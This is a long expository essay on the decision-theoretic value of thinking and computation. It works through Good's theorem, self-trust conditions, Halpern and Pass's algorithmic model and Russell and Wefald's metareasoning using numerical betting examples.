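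Suppose the student could bet on the formula at the stakes of the pi bet, winning 10 if it is a logical truth and losing 12 if it isn't. Working out only the first row is worth nothing, because even a good result leaves the student's credence at 1/2, below the 6/11 needed to accept the bet. Working out both rows is worth 1/4 × 10 = 2.5. Both values are at least zero, as the theorem requires.

Pettigrew also uses the theorem to explain when logical ignorance is a fault. If a truth is easy to establish and might matter to a decision, someone who doesn't establish it passes up expected utility. Ignorance of a hard truth can be rational, because finding it out may take more effort than it is worth. This is a good answer to the worry that Hacking's approach excuses laziness.

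The student's steps fit Good's proof because each one rules out only worlds that are not actual. But real reasoning includes mistakes, and a student who fills in a row wrongly rules out the actual world, then conditions correctly on something false.

### Trusting one's later credences

Much reasoning doesn't deliver a tidy proposition to condition on. A person may turn a problem over for an hour and simply come away more confident. Skyrms extends the theorem to such cases by dropping every assumption about how the change of mind comes about. He keeps only what he calls condition (M):

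P(A, given that my later credence in A will be c) = c

If this holds for every claim that bears on the decision, the agent can treat what its later credences will be as the information it is going to learn. The act that will look best later is then also best according to its current credences, conditional on its coming to have those later ones. Good's proof then works as before. It applies to deliberation if the agent trusts its deliberation in this sense. The self-trust theorem for logical induction is an approximate version of the same condition.

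(M) is stronger than the requirement that present credence equal expected future credence. The agent that always reaches the wrong answer meets that weaker requirement. So does a less extreme agent whose reasoning about the digit ends in certainty of "even" half the time and certainty of "odd" half the time, whatever the truth, because its expected later credence in "even" is still 0.5.

Without thinking, this agent refuses the bet and gets 0. If it thinks, it accepts whenever it concludes "even". There is a probability of 0.25 that it does so and the digit is even, and a probability of 0.25 that it does so and the digit is odd. Otherwise it refuses. Its expected utility is

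0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × (−12) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5

The agent therefore expects to lose 0.5 by thinking, even though thinking is free. Condition (M) fails because the agent's current credence in "even", given that it will become certain of "even", is 0.5 rather than 1.

Skyrms points out that a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can exploit any violation of (M). Suppose a ticket pays 1 if this agent's conclusion turns out to be right. Before thinking, the agent would sell the ticket for 0.5. After thinking, it is certain of its conclusion and would buy the ticket back for 0.99, so it loses 0.49 whatever the digit is.

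Imperfect reasoning can still be worthwhile. Suppose the agent always ends up certain of its conclusion, and let r be the probability that the conclusion is right, whichever parity is true. The expected value of thinking is then 11r − 6, which is 5 for a perfect reasoner and −0.5 for one that does no better than chance. It is positive when r is above 6/11. At r = 0.9, thinking is worth 3.9, although (M) still fails.

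However, an overconfident reasoner is safe only at some stakes. If the loss on an odd digit were 100 instead of 12, the agent with r = 0.9 would again expect to lose 0.5 by thinking, since 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100) = −0.5. Pettigrew reports a result by Kevin Dorst and colleagues that an agent is safe in every decision exactly when it meets a condition they call Total Trust. The condition is that, for any quantity and any threshold, the agent now expects the quantity to be at least the threshold, on the supposition that its later self will expect this too. Total Trust is slightly weaker than (M), but a reasoner that becomes certain and is right only 90% of the time does not meet it.

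False conclusions aren't always harmful. Pettigrew describes a case with four possible worlds in which the agent always comes to believe it is in the wrong one, but the same act is always best in both that world and the real one. Similarly, an agent that miscalculated a digit of pi as 6 when it was 4 would still accept the bet and win.

### Doubting how one will respond

An agent may be unsure whether its reasoning will go wrong. Skyrms noted that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will condition. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) uses this point to argue that a rational agent should sometimes refuse free information.

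Neth imagines Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. She wins 1 if she is right, loses 2 if she is wrong, and gets 0 if she declines. She can look at the first toss before deciding. If she updates by conditioning, the first toss won't affect her choice, since the tosses are independent. But she thinks there is a small probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and bet on it. That bet has expected utility −1/2, so looking at the first toss lowers her expected utility by ε/2.

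In a second case, the first toss is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and if the first toss lands heads, Ann's credence that the second will too should be 2/3. She can now make a moderate bet, which wins or loses 1, or a reckless one, which wins 2 or loses 10. After conditioning she would make the moderate bet, for an expected utility of 1/3. If she overreacts to the first toss she will make the reckless bet, which by her present lights has an expected utility of −2. Looking is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her overreact to a credence of exactly 0.9, at which the two bets tie, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.)

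Ann may never make either mistake, but she can't rule out making one, and Neth argues convincingly that she shouldn't. Whether she will condition is an empirical question, and she may have seen people like her get it wrong. Arguments that she ought to condition don't show that she should be certain she will, just as someone can plan to run a race without being certain of finishing it. Neth also denies that the bookmaker's sure gain shows an agent like Ann to be irrational, and compares her loss to the cost of insurance.

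Neth proves that even slight doubt of this kind makes free information harmful in some possible decision, and that such doubt never makes information more valuable. Both results assume that the agent's departures from conditioning are unrelated to which act is best. That assumption is less likely to hold when the information comes from reasoning than when it comes from a coin toss. For example, a mathematician who jumps to a conclusion her argument doesn't yet support, and is usually right, benefits from departing from conditioning.

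Free thinking may hurt only in unusual decisions. Suppose the agent in the pi bet assigns probability ε to its reasoning being no better than chance, and otherwise expects it to be perfect. Thinking is then worth 5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε, or 5 − 5.5ε, which is positive when ε is below 10/11. An agent with ordinary doubts about its arithmetic should therefore do the calculation. It has more reason to hesitate when a mistaken conclusion would lead it to risk far more than it could gain from a correct one.

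### Discounting one's own conclusions

A natural reply is that an agent that knows its reasoning is unreliable should condition on having reached the answer "even", not on the answer being even. If its reasoning is no better than chance, its credence stays at 0.5, it refuses the bet, and thinking is worth 0 instead of −0.5. If its reasoning is right 90% of the time, its credence rises to 0.9, and it accepts the bet when the possible loss is 12 but refuses when it is 100. Since the agent is now conditioning on something true, Good's theorem applies again. Pettigrew attributes the general form of this rule to Miriam Schoenfield, who showed that when evidence may be false or ambiguous, the best plan is to condition on having received it.

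To follow the rule, the agent must know what evidence it has received, which is not always possible. Pettigrew discusses Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with no markings, whose single hand points to one of twelve hours. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the time to the true hour and the hours on either side. If the hand is at 2, they are left with 1, 2 and 3, and become twice as confident in "odd" as in "even". They would always lean towards the wrong parity, and a bet on "even" at the stakes of the pi bet would cost them 6 on average. If they could tell which three hours their glance had left open, they could work out that the hand was at the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether they can tell this. Pettigrew suspects such cases are rarer in logical reasoning. That seems right, because a calculation normally leaves a result that one can read.

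The agent also needs to know roughly how reliable its reasoning is, and it must discount its conclusions accordingly before it becomes certain of them. Once it accepts a conclusion as proved, it gives that conclusion a credence of 1, which conditioning can never lower.

The reply fails when the fault lies in how the agent weighs evidence. Ann sees the first toss correctly and knows what she should infer from it about the second. Telling her to discount her reaction amounts to telling her not to commit the fallacy, and she already intends not to. Someone too tired to add up reliably may also be too tired to judge how unreliable they are. Such agents can protect themselves only by deciding beforehand. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, so he arranged not to hear it and to be unable to act on it if he did.

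An agent can often find a less drastic arrangement. Suppose the earlier reasoner, which is right 90% of the time, always ends up certain, and stands to win 10 or lose 100, can bind itself to do the calculation twice and accept only if both runs give "even". If the errors are independent, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 3.55, compared with −0.5 for a single run. If the second run would repeat any mistake made in the first, it doesn't help.

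### Thinking about what one wants

A person can also be unsure what they value, and thinking may settle that too. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a parallel theorem for this case in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Under fairly general conditions, an agent gains in expectation by refining its values before it acts.

In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and neither sees any advantage in sharing it rather than fighting for all of it. After thinking about it, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind. They can now distinguish better and worse ways of sharing the orange. The value of sharing it in some unspecified way lies between the values of the specific ways, so choosing the best specific way is at least as good as choosing the unspecified option. This holds for much the same reason that choosing after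 learning is at least as good as choosing before.

The agents in this model also obey a reflection principle, so they can't expect in advance that thinking will shift their judgements in a particular direction. The model therefore doesn't describe someone who suspects that an hour of soul-searching will mostly produce excuses for what they already wanted to do.

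## The value of computational information when the agent chooses an algorithm

Good's theorem applies only when thinking is free. In the pi bet, calculating the digit seemed worthwhile at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 8. Halpern and Pass reach both conclusions by having the agent choose an algorithm instead of an act. Running the algorithm has some cost, and its output is the act.

### The model

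An algorithm here is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer program. The agent has a set of programs to choose from. It also has an input t, such as a number to test for primality, and the world is in some state s. The agent's credences P(s, t) cover every combination of state and input. For each program M, the model specifies two things:

O(M, s, t) = the act that M outputs on input t in state s

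C(M, s, t) = the cost of running M on input t in state s

Utility depends on the state, the input, the act and the cost, so the expected utility of choosing M is

EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

The cost can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it. Most of the examples subtract the cost from the payoff.

Halpern and Pass let a program's output and running time on a given input vary with the state because the agent doesn't know them, even though both are mathematical facts and so should be the same in every state. An agent that thinks M has a 2/3 chance of finishing within a million steps has a credence of 2/3 in the states where M does so. The state also settles whether the input is prime, so the agent can be unsure whether M's output is right. Many of these states are impossible in Hintikka's sense.

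In the pi bet, the agent might have three programs. "Refuse" and "Accept" output their acts at once, with no utility deducted for computation. "Calculate" works out the digit, with c deducted, and accepts only if the digit is even. If the agent is sure that Calculate works, the three programs have expected utilities of 0, −1 and 5 − c. The agent picks Calculate when c is 3, for an expected utility of 2, and Refuse when c is 8. If the agent thinks Calculate gets the parity right only 90% of the time, the program's expected utility before the deduction falls from 5 to 3.9, so it is still worth running when c is 3.

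### The measure

Suppose the agent can learn something about the state before it picks a program. What it learns is a cell q of a partition, which is a division of the states into groups, such as those where the digit is even and those where it is odd. Write u_M for the utility of running M, and E_q for an expectation taken after conditioning on q. The value of computational information is then

VCI = E[sup_M E_q(u_M)] − sup_M E(u_M)

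In the first term, the agent chooses a program based on what it has learned, while in the second it chooses one program without learning anything. "Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that no program's expected utility exceeds. The formula uses it instead of a maximum because an infinite set of programs may have no best member. For example, each program might be slightly better than the one before, with none reaching the limit.

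If someone tells the pi bettor the parity, it can run Accept or Refuse as appropriate, for an expected utility of 5. When calculating costs 3, the bettor could get 2 by calculating the parity itself, so the information is worth 3. When calculating costs 8, the bettor would otherwise refuse and get 0, so the information is worth 5. In general, when calculating costs c, the information is worth the smaller of c and 5. It can't be worth more than c because the bettor could calculate the parity itself. This value differs from the net benefit of doing the calculation, 5 − c, which is closer to what the computer scientist Eric Horvitz calls the value of computation.

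The value of computational information is never negative, and the proof is Good's with programs in place of acts. For any program M,

E(u_M) = E[E_q(u_M)] ≤ E[sup_N E_q(u_N)]

The equality averages M's expected utility over the cells, and the inequality holds because M's expected utility in each cell is at most the supremum for that cell. Since the inequality holds for every M, the right-hand side is at least sup_M E(u_M).

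The proof still holds when programs use resources to run, because u_M already accounts for them. But it assumes that the agent uses no resources to receive the message, condition on it or switch programs, and that it makes no mistakes in doing so. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent like Neth's Ann, who fears that she will overreact to what she sees.

### Choosing the program before the information arrives

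Halpern and Pass also give a version in which the agent commits itself to a program first:

sup_M E[E_q(u_M)] − sup_M E(u_M)

Taken literally, this formula always equals 0, by the equality used in the proof. It makes sense only if the programs in the first term receive q as an extra input and can act on it, which is what Halpern and Pass intend.

The order can matter a great deal. Suppose that a catalogue lists 1,000 algorithms, exactly one of which solves the agent's problem. A solution is worth 10, giving up is worth 1, and each algorithm that the agent builds into its program costs 0.01. An agent that learns the catalogue number of the right algorithm and then chooses a program gets 9.99, a gain of 8.99 over giving up. An agent that has to choose first must build in every algorithm it wants to be able to use. With k of them, and giving up when the number it hears is not among them, its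 expected utility is

10 × k/1,000 + 1 × (1 − k/1,000) − 0.01k = 1 − 0.001k

It does best to build in none, and the information is worth nothing to it.

Halpern and Pass prefer the original measure for most purposes because an agent may be willing to put a lot of work into a problem after learning something about it. That seems right for a person deciding how much to pay for a hint. The alternative suits a device whose software is fixed at the factory and can't be changed in response to the data it later receives.

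### One-line programs that state the answer

When an agent knows its input before choosing a program, advice to run the best program is no more useful than advice to give the right answer. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a particular number is prime. One available program just prints "prime" and stops, and another just prints "not prime" and stops. Whatever the number is, one of these two programs is correct and no program is faster, so that one is the best.

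In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider an agent that must say whether an odd number of about 30 digits is prime, or pass. A right answer is worth 2, a wrong one −1,000 and a pass 1. Any real test of primality subtracts 2 from the payoff, while printing a fixed answer subtracts nothing. An agent that chooses its program before seeing the number should pass. Testing would leave it with 2 − 2 = 0, and always answering "not prime" would be worth roughly −27, since about 3% of these numbers are prime. Yet for each particular number, the program that just prints the right answer is worth 2. In standard decision theory, a policy that is best on average is also best for each input that might come up, but this no longer holds when computation reduces the payoff.

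The agent can avoid the difficulty by choosing an algorithm before it knows the input, because no fixed answer is right for every number. This assumption is reasonable for software that will handle many cases, but the pi bettor is betting on only one digit and already knows its position. For such an agent, the model must include impossible states, so that the program that prints "prime" is right in one state and wrong in another. At the stakes above, printing "prime" beats passing only if the agent's credence that the number is prime exceeds 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999.

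Schwarz's argument in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* helps show why these states matter. An agent can go left, go right, or calculate which direction has the higher expected utility and then go that way. Schwarz assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the facts that determine how each direction turns out. Calculating is then a lottery between left and right with a fee, so it can't be better than taking the better of the two.

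The assumption is reasonable for his case, since the agent's own credences and desires determine which option has the higher expected utility. It is false for the pi bet, because Calculate accepts in exactly the states where the digit is even. All of its value comes from this match between output and truth. If the output were independent of the parity, Calculate would be worth −0.5 before costs, as it is for the reasoner whose conclusions are no better than chance.

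In a comment under his post, Schwarz says that letting agents choose between algorithms may not address the central problem, and that their credences over impossible worlds deserve a closer look. The pi bet supports this view. Letting the agent choose between programs allows the model to include the costs of calculating, but calculating has a benefit only because the agent has credences in states that mathematics rules out.

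### Being told a good primality test

The main worked example in Halpern and Pass concerns inputs below 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The agent can use any of a finite set of programs that stop within 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and running them doesn't reduce its payoff. The agent is sure that at least one of the programs always gives the right answer, but doesn't know which. A right answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1. The example doesn't give a payoff for wrong answers, so we assume −10, to match the equal gain and loss of 1,000 in the informal version.

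With a good program, the agent would always get 10, so the value of being told one is 10 minus the expected payoff the agent can already achieve. If every number below 2⁴⁰ is equally likely, fewer than 4% of inputs are prime. Always answering "not prime" then has an expected payoff of about 9.25, so the good program adds no more than 0.75.

If half the inputs are prime, always answering "not prime" has an expected value of 0, so the agent would do better to pass. Halpern and Pass expect its best program to be worth not much more than 1, since a crude test would often run out of time and have to pass. They therefore estimate that being told a good program is worth close to 9.

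That figure is too high if the non-primes are chosen at random, because about half of them are even. A program that answers "not prime" to even numbers and "prime" to odd ones would be right about 76% of the time and have an expected utility of about 5.2. Learning a good program would then add at most 4.8, and less if the agent also tried dividing by 3 and 5. The value can be near 9 only if the questioner chooses non-primes without small factors and the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 8. With a smaller penalty, guessing would be better than passing.

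The agent might instead learn whether one particular program is good. Let g be its credence that the program is good, and suppose that the inputs are still difficult and that a bad program is right half the time. Running the program untested is worth 10g, which beats passing only if g is above 0.1. If g is below 0.1, the agent would pass without the information, so the information is worth 9g. If g is above 0.1, the agent would run the program without the information, so the information is worth 1 − g, because it lets the agent pass if the program is bad. The value is at most 0.9 in either case, a tenth of the value of being told of a good program, because learning that one program is bad doesn't help the agent find a good one.

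### The safe

To value a hint about the million-dollar safe's 40-digit combination, Halpern and Pass again allow only programs that stop within 2²⁰ steps, and count each attempt as one step. Without a hint, the agent can try 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ combinations. Its chance of success is 1 in 2²⁰, so its best expected payoff is about $0.95. If the hint gives the first 20 digits, the agent can try all 2²⁰ remaining combinations and is certain to get the million dollars. The hint is therefore worth about $999,999.

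This depends heavily on the hard deadline. In the first version of the example, the prize is worth only 10, and a program that runs past 2²⁰ steps incurs a penalty of 10, however long it runs. If that were the only penalty when the prize was a million, the agent would accept it, try all the combinations and open the safe unaided. The hint would then be worth only the 10 it saved.

A charge for each attempt is more realistic. Suppose each attempt costs a millionth of a dollar. Without the hint, the agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average, which cost about $550,000, still less than the prize. With the hint, the average cost falls to about 50 cents, so the hint is worth about $550,000. If attempts cost ten times as much, searching without the hint would cost more than the prize, so the agent wouldn't try, and the hint would be worth almost the full $1 million.

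The standard theory can also account for this example, because the hint's value comes from the limit on what the agent can do, not from logical uncertainty. The combination is an ordinary unknown, since nothing the agent knows determines it. We could keep the standard model and list as acts all the ways of trying up to 2²⁰ combinations. The best of these acts is worth $0.95 before the hint and $1 million after it. The standard value of information is therefore also about $999,999, and a logically omniscient agent with the same limit on attempts would pay just as much. The standard formula gave 0 only when the list of acts left out the attempts or allowed unlimited ones.

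Suppose instead that a number of about 600 digits appears on the safe's door, and the agent knows that the combination is the smaller of the number's two prime factors, each about 300 digits long. This information determines the combination. An omniscient agent would enter the combination at the first attempt, so a hint would have no value to that agent. A bounded agent can check any candidate with a single division, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time.

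In Halpern and Pass's model, each state now contains a different candidate for the smaller factor, and all but one of the states are impossible. The agent's list includes the one-line program that enters the right combination, but this program succeeds in only one state, so its expected utility is close to 0, like that of every other program the agent has the resources to run. Suppose the agent then learns the first half of the factor's digits. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 how to find the rest quickly from these. With this hint the agent expects to open the safe, so the hint is worth nearly a million dollars, but the standard formula puts its value at 0. A limit on attempts no longer makes any difference.

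An agent that had never heard of Coppersmith's method, or gave it little chance of succeeding, would pay almost nothing for half the digits, and an agent without the digits would pay almost nothing for the method. Together they are worth a million dollars to an agent that lacks both, so it makes no sense to value such information piece by piece and add up the results.

### Conversation

So far the agent has received information passively, but it might also be able to ask questions. Halpern and Pass define the value of conversation with an informant, which is a program I that has access to the true state and exchanges messages with the agent's program:

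VC(I) = sup_M E(u_M when M talks to I) − sup_M E(u_M when M talks to a silent program)

The agent commits to one program for the whole exchange. This arrangement seemed less natural for a single hint, but it is used here because it includes the computation needed to compose questions and interpret the replies.

In one example, the agent gets a utility of 100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, and nothing for a wrong guess. Without help, its expected utility is 1. If the informant answers seven yes/no questions, the agent can find the number by asking whether it is above 50, then halving the remaining range with each question. This raises its expected utility to 100, so the conversation is worth 99.

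If computing doesn't reduce the agent's utility, the value of a conversation is the value of information. The agent works out the value of reading the transcript that each way of conducting the conversation would produce, and takes the highest. If computing does reduce utility, the value of the conversation can differ from that of the best transcript. Suppose the informant multiplies two large primes, sends the agent the product, and reveals the secret number only if the agent replies with the factors. The best possible transcript is still worth 99, since it contains the number. But if factoring takes too much computation to be worthwhile, the agent won't attempt it, and Halpern and Pass put the value of the conversation at 0 or close to it. The same agent would pay up to 99 for the two primes, which are unrelated to the secret number except that the informant asks for them.

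### Faster computers and zero-knowledge proofs

An agent can also benefit from a faster computer. The value of a speedup is the agent's highest achievable expected utility with the lower running costs, minus the highest achievable with the present ones. In the pi bet, a computer that halves the cost of calculating is worth 1.5 if the cost was 3, because the agent would have calculated anyway. It is worth 1 if the cost was 8, since calculating now costs 4 and yields 5. It is worth nothing if the cost was 12, because the new cost of 6 still exceeds the yield. Its value is highest, at 2.5, if the cost was 5, the point at which calculating on the old computer stops being worthwhile.

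Halpern and Pass use speedups to bound what an agent can gain from a zero-knowledge proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s. A prover exchanges messages with a verifier and convinces it that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover can show that a large number is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. To prove that nothing else is revealed, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces transcripts indistinguishable from real ones without interacting with the prover. The verifier could run the simulator itself, so it gains nothing from the transcript that it couldn't have computed alone.

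But the verifier might have needed far longer to compute it alone. In *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, Pass (2006) imagines a verifier that takes n⁵⁰ steps in 1% of conversations and n steps in the rest. Under earlier definitions, a proof can count as zero-knowledge even if the simulator nearly always needs about n⁵⁰ steps. The verifier would then have good reason to talk to the prover, because it could usually get in n steps what would take about n⁵⁰ alone. Micali and Pass proposed a stricter notion, precise zero knowledge, which ties the simulator's time to the time the verifier took in that particular conversation. The verifier must be able to reconstruct alone, in 2t steps for example, whatever it can see in t steps with the prover.

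More generally, a proof has precision p(n, t) if, for a statement n bits long, the simulator needs at most p(n, t) steps to produce a conversation in which the verifier takes t steps. In *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, Pandey, Pass and colleagues use a standard cryptographic assumption to construct protocols that come close to a constant slowdown, with simulators that take time of order t^(1+ε) for any ε above 0. These protocols cover every problem in NP (roughly, those whose solutions are easy to check) and work even if the verifier runs many sessions at once.

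Halpern and Pass prove that talking to the prover in a zero-knowledge proof with precision p is worth no more than a speedup by p. If the precision is 2t, the conversation is worth no more to the agent than a computer twice as fast.

The paper leaves the proof to a longer version, but the idea is simple, at least when the simulated transcripts have exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. For any program that talks to the prover, there is another that runs the simulator and then does whatever the original would have done after that conversation. The new program chooses the same acts with the same probabilities. It takes at most p(n, t) steps where the original took t. The faster computer makes up for the extra steps, so with it the agent can do at least as well alone as it could by talking to the prover.

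The theorem requires that the agent never prefer to compute more, which rules out people who enjoy puzzles. The agent must also already know the statement and that it is true, so the theorem doesn't limit the value of being convinced. A proof that the digit of pi is even could be worth 5 to a bettor who had been unsure, whatever the proof's precision. The theorem applies only to what the bettor could learn beyond that conclusion.

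The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what every program outputs and what resources it uses. Computing still matters to such an agent because it has to choose one program for all inputs and running that program uses resources, but the agent is not logically uncertain about its programs. The theorem therefore has little bearing on someone who is unsure whether an algorithm works, and it would be useful to know how much of it holds without this assumption.

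### Costs that can explain any behaviour

The measure is only as good as the cost function, which Halpern and Pass deliberately leave open. They use this freedom to explain some well-known biases. In one example, an agent guesses whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and receives a payoff of 1 if it is right. It can first read a series of signals, each correct with the same probability, but reading each one has a cost. Suppose that signals are correct 70% of the time and cost 0.02 each, and that the agent decides in advance how many to read. Its expected payoff, minus the cost of reading, is 0.724 with three signals, 0.737 with five and 0.734 with seven. The agent should read five and ignore the rest, so to an observer it would seem to give too much weight to first impressions.

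The effort of comparing options may also explain a preference for the status quo. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older staff who already had a plan took up the new options much less often than new staff did. If comparing plans takes effort, someone who is happy enough with their current plan may have good reason not to look at the others.

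These explanations are plausible, but a suitable cost could make almost any behaviour look rational. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework can account for any strategy by assuming that switching to another would be costly. They reply that people really do stick with strategies they know are not the best, because changing is a nuisance. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how large the cost was in a given case. They suggest that experiments could measure the cost of computing in particular games. Without such measurements, if an agent refuses to pay for a hint, the hint may have been of little use to it, or the modeller may have got the costs wrong.

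### What the agent gets for free

Halpern and Pass point out that their model covers only one-shot decisions, in which the agent picks a program, runs it and acts on the output. A program can contain its own rule for when to stop, but the agent can't switch to a different program partway through, as a person might after finding a calculation harder than expected.

The model also deducts no utility for the computation behind the agent's credences about programs, its utilities, or its search for the best program on the list. To decide whether to run Calculate, the pi bettor needs a credence that it will give the right answer and an estimate of how much utility will be deducted for running it. Arriving at these may itself take a calculation, which threatens a regress. Halpern and Pass think they could have the programs compute probabilities and utilities too, and deduct utility for that computation.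 But an agent that doesn't yet have a probability for each state can't maximise expected utility, so they would need another account of what makes a choice optimal. One option they mention is to start with a set of possible probabilities and choose the act whose worst-case expected utility is highest.

Finally, the agent in the model has every program in front of it from the start, whereas a chess player has to work to find promising lines of play before comparing them. Halpern and Pass sketch an alternative in which the agent begins with a few programs that it understands well. One of these is "thinking", which may produce more programs or better estimates of how good the existing ones are. The agent can act when it believes it has enough good options, or go back to thinking at any time, but the sketch doesn't include a way to calculate whether another round of thinking is worthwhile.

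## The value of a single computation

In a separate tradition in decision analysis and computer science, the agent can think for a while, look at what it has found, and then decide whether to think further. Each piece of thinking is treated as an act that uses time or other resources. The agent should perform it if it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth more than those resources.

### Pricing an analysis before running it

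James Matheson, a decision analyst at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out the approach in a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His example is a company bidding for a contract. The lowest competing bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the company's bid b is lower, it wins and must do the work, at a cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

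A bid of b wins with probability (2 − b)/2. If the company expects the work to cost m, its expected profit is ½(b − m)(2 − b), which is highest when b = 1 + m/2. At present m is 0.5, so the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 0.28125.

The company could first study its costs more closely. Matheson supposes that a thorough analysis would leave some uncertainty but raise the expected cost to 2/3 or lower it to 1/3, with equal probability. The company would then bid about 1.33 or 1.17, and its expected profit, averaged over the two results, would be $284,722. The analysis is worth about $3,500, the increase in expected profit over bidding without it. Knowing the cost exactly would be worth about $10,400.

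Matheson requires the company's present probabilities to equal the average of those it might have after the analysis. Otherwise, the company could make an analysis look valuable just by expecting good news from it.

A cheaper option is Monte Carlo simulation, where the company models its costs and draws random outcomes from the model. Matheson gives a formula for the value of any number of samples, so the company can choose the number with the highest value after subtracting their cost. In the bidding example, a single sample is worth about $1,160, a third as much as the whole analysis. If the analysis costs $5,000 and a sample costs $500, the company should skip the analysis and draw at least one sample.

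Matheson's "analysis" includes both calculating and consulting experts. The same formulas apply to both and require only a probability for each possible result. The standard axioms forbid such credences about the results of pure calculation, so his method relies on one of the ways of relaxing those axioms.

I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that a chess program could use the same idea to decide which lines of play to examine. He later distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes, from "type II", which takes them into account.

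### A quick check or the full calculation

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied this idea to programs that advise physicians. He splits the value of computing into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best act available, given what the program has computed so far. The inference-related value covers the drawbacks of computing, such as a delay in treatment or a recommendation that the physician can't follow. The net value of a computation is the gain in object-related value minus the added loss from these drawbacks.

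If the agent will act as soon as computation c finishes, this gives

VOC(c) = Σₓ P(c outputs x) × maxₐ EU(a, given that c outputs x) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

This is the ordinary value of information, with the output of c as the unknown, minus the cost of running c.

Suppose the agent in the pi bet can choose between two computations. The full calculation always gives the right parity and costs 4. A quick check costs 1 but uses too few decimal places to guarantee the right answer. It is right 80% of the time, whichever parity is true.

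If the check gives "even", the agent's credence in "even" rises to 0.8, and accepting the bet is worth 22 × 0.8 − 12 = 5.6. If it gives "odd", the agent refuses and gets 0. The two results are equally likely, so the check is worth 2.8, or 1.8 after its cost. The full calculation is worth 5, or 1 after its cost, so the agent should run the check instead.

After the check, the full calculation isn't worth its cost of 4. After "even", it would protect the agent from a 20% chance of losing 12, which is worth 2.4. After "odd", it would recover a 20% chance of winning 10, which is worth 2. If the full calculation had cost less than 3.2, the agent would have done better to do it without the check.

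Horvitz thought such cases were common. The time needed for exact probabilistic reasoning can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and he argued that under a deadline a rough method often has a higher expected value than a complete analysis. He criticised computer scientists for judging algorithms mainly by how long they take to finish, as if an unfinished result had no value. A partly sorted file may still be useful, and so may a range for a probability. He wanted methods whose results improve smoothly as they run, even though these usually take longer to finish.

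### When no single step is worth taking

With such a method, the agent can measure the benefit of each step as it goes. Other calculations have no benefit until they are finished. Suppose a bet depends on two uncomputed digits of pi. The agent wins 10 if their sum is even and loses 12 if it is odd, and each digit costs 1 to compute.

Computing the first digit leaves the agent's credence in an even sum at 0.5, whatever the digit is. The agent would still refuse the bet, so by the formula the computation has a value of 0 − 1 = −1. The same is true of the second digit if the agent starts there. An agent that judges one step at a time therefore never begins, and gets 0. If it computed both digits, it would know whether the sum is even. That knowledge is worth 5, so its net gain would be 5 − 2 = 3.

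Weak evidence can cause the same problem. A check that is right 54% of the time is worth nothing in the original pi bet, because a credence of 0.54 is just below the 6/11 needed to accept. But if two such independent checks both give "even", the agent's credence rises to about 0.58 and it should take the bet.

This mistake comes from what Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald called the single-step assumption, that an agent can value each computation as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they showed that the assumption is untenable in general, but still used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program examined the positions with the highest estimated value of computation. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only the branches that can't affect the result, while examining significantly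 fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from how they chose which positions to examine. The assumption probably does less harm in Othello than in the two-digit bet because looking at one more position can often change which move seems best.

In 1991 Russell and Wefald gave a definition that doesn't rely on the shortcut. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations. By this definition, computing the first digit is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and computing the second is then worth 5 − 1 = 4. The definition gives the right answer, but to apply it the agent has to know which later computations would be best.

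### Thinking as a sequential decision problem

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) handle this by treating deliberation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions and whose prospects depend only on its current state. Here a state is the list of results the agent has computed so far, which determines what it believes. In each state the agent can either run another computation, at some loss of utility, or stop and take the act that looks best.

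Let V(s) be the expected utility of being in state s and making the best decisions from then on, including decisions about what to compute. Then

V(s) = max{ maxₐ EU(a, given s), max over c of [ −cost(c) + expected V of the state after c ] }

The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of the best way to continue. When the number of possible computations is finite, the agent can solve this by working backwards. In the two-digit bet, an agent that knows both digits gets 10 if the sum is even and 0 if it is odd, for an average of 5. An agent that knows one digit can stop and get 0, or pay 1 to compute the other and expect 5, so V is 4. An agent that knows neither can stop and get 0, or pay 1 to reach a state worth 4, so V is 3 and it should start computing.

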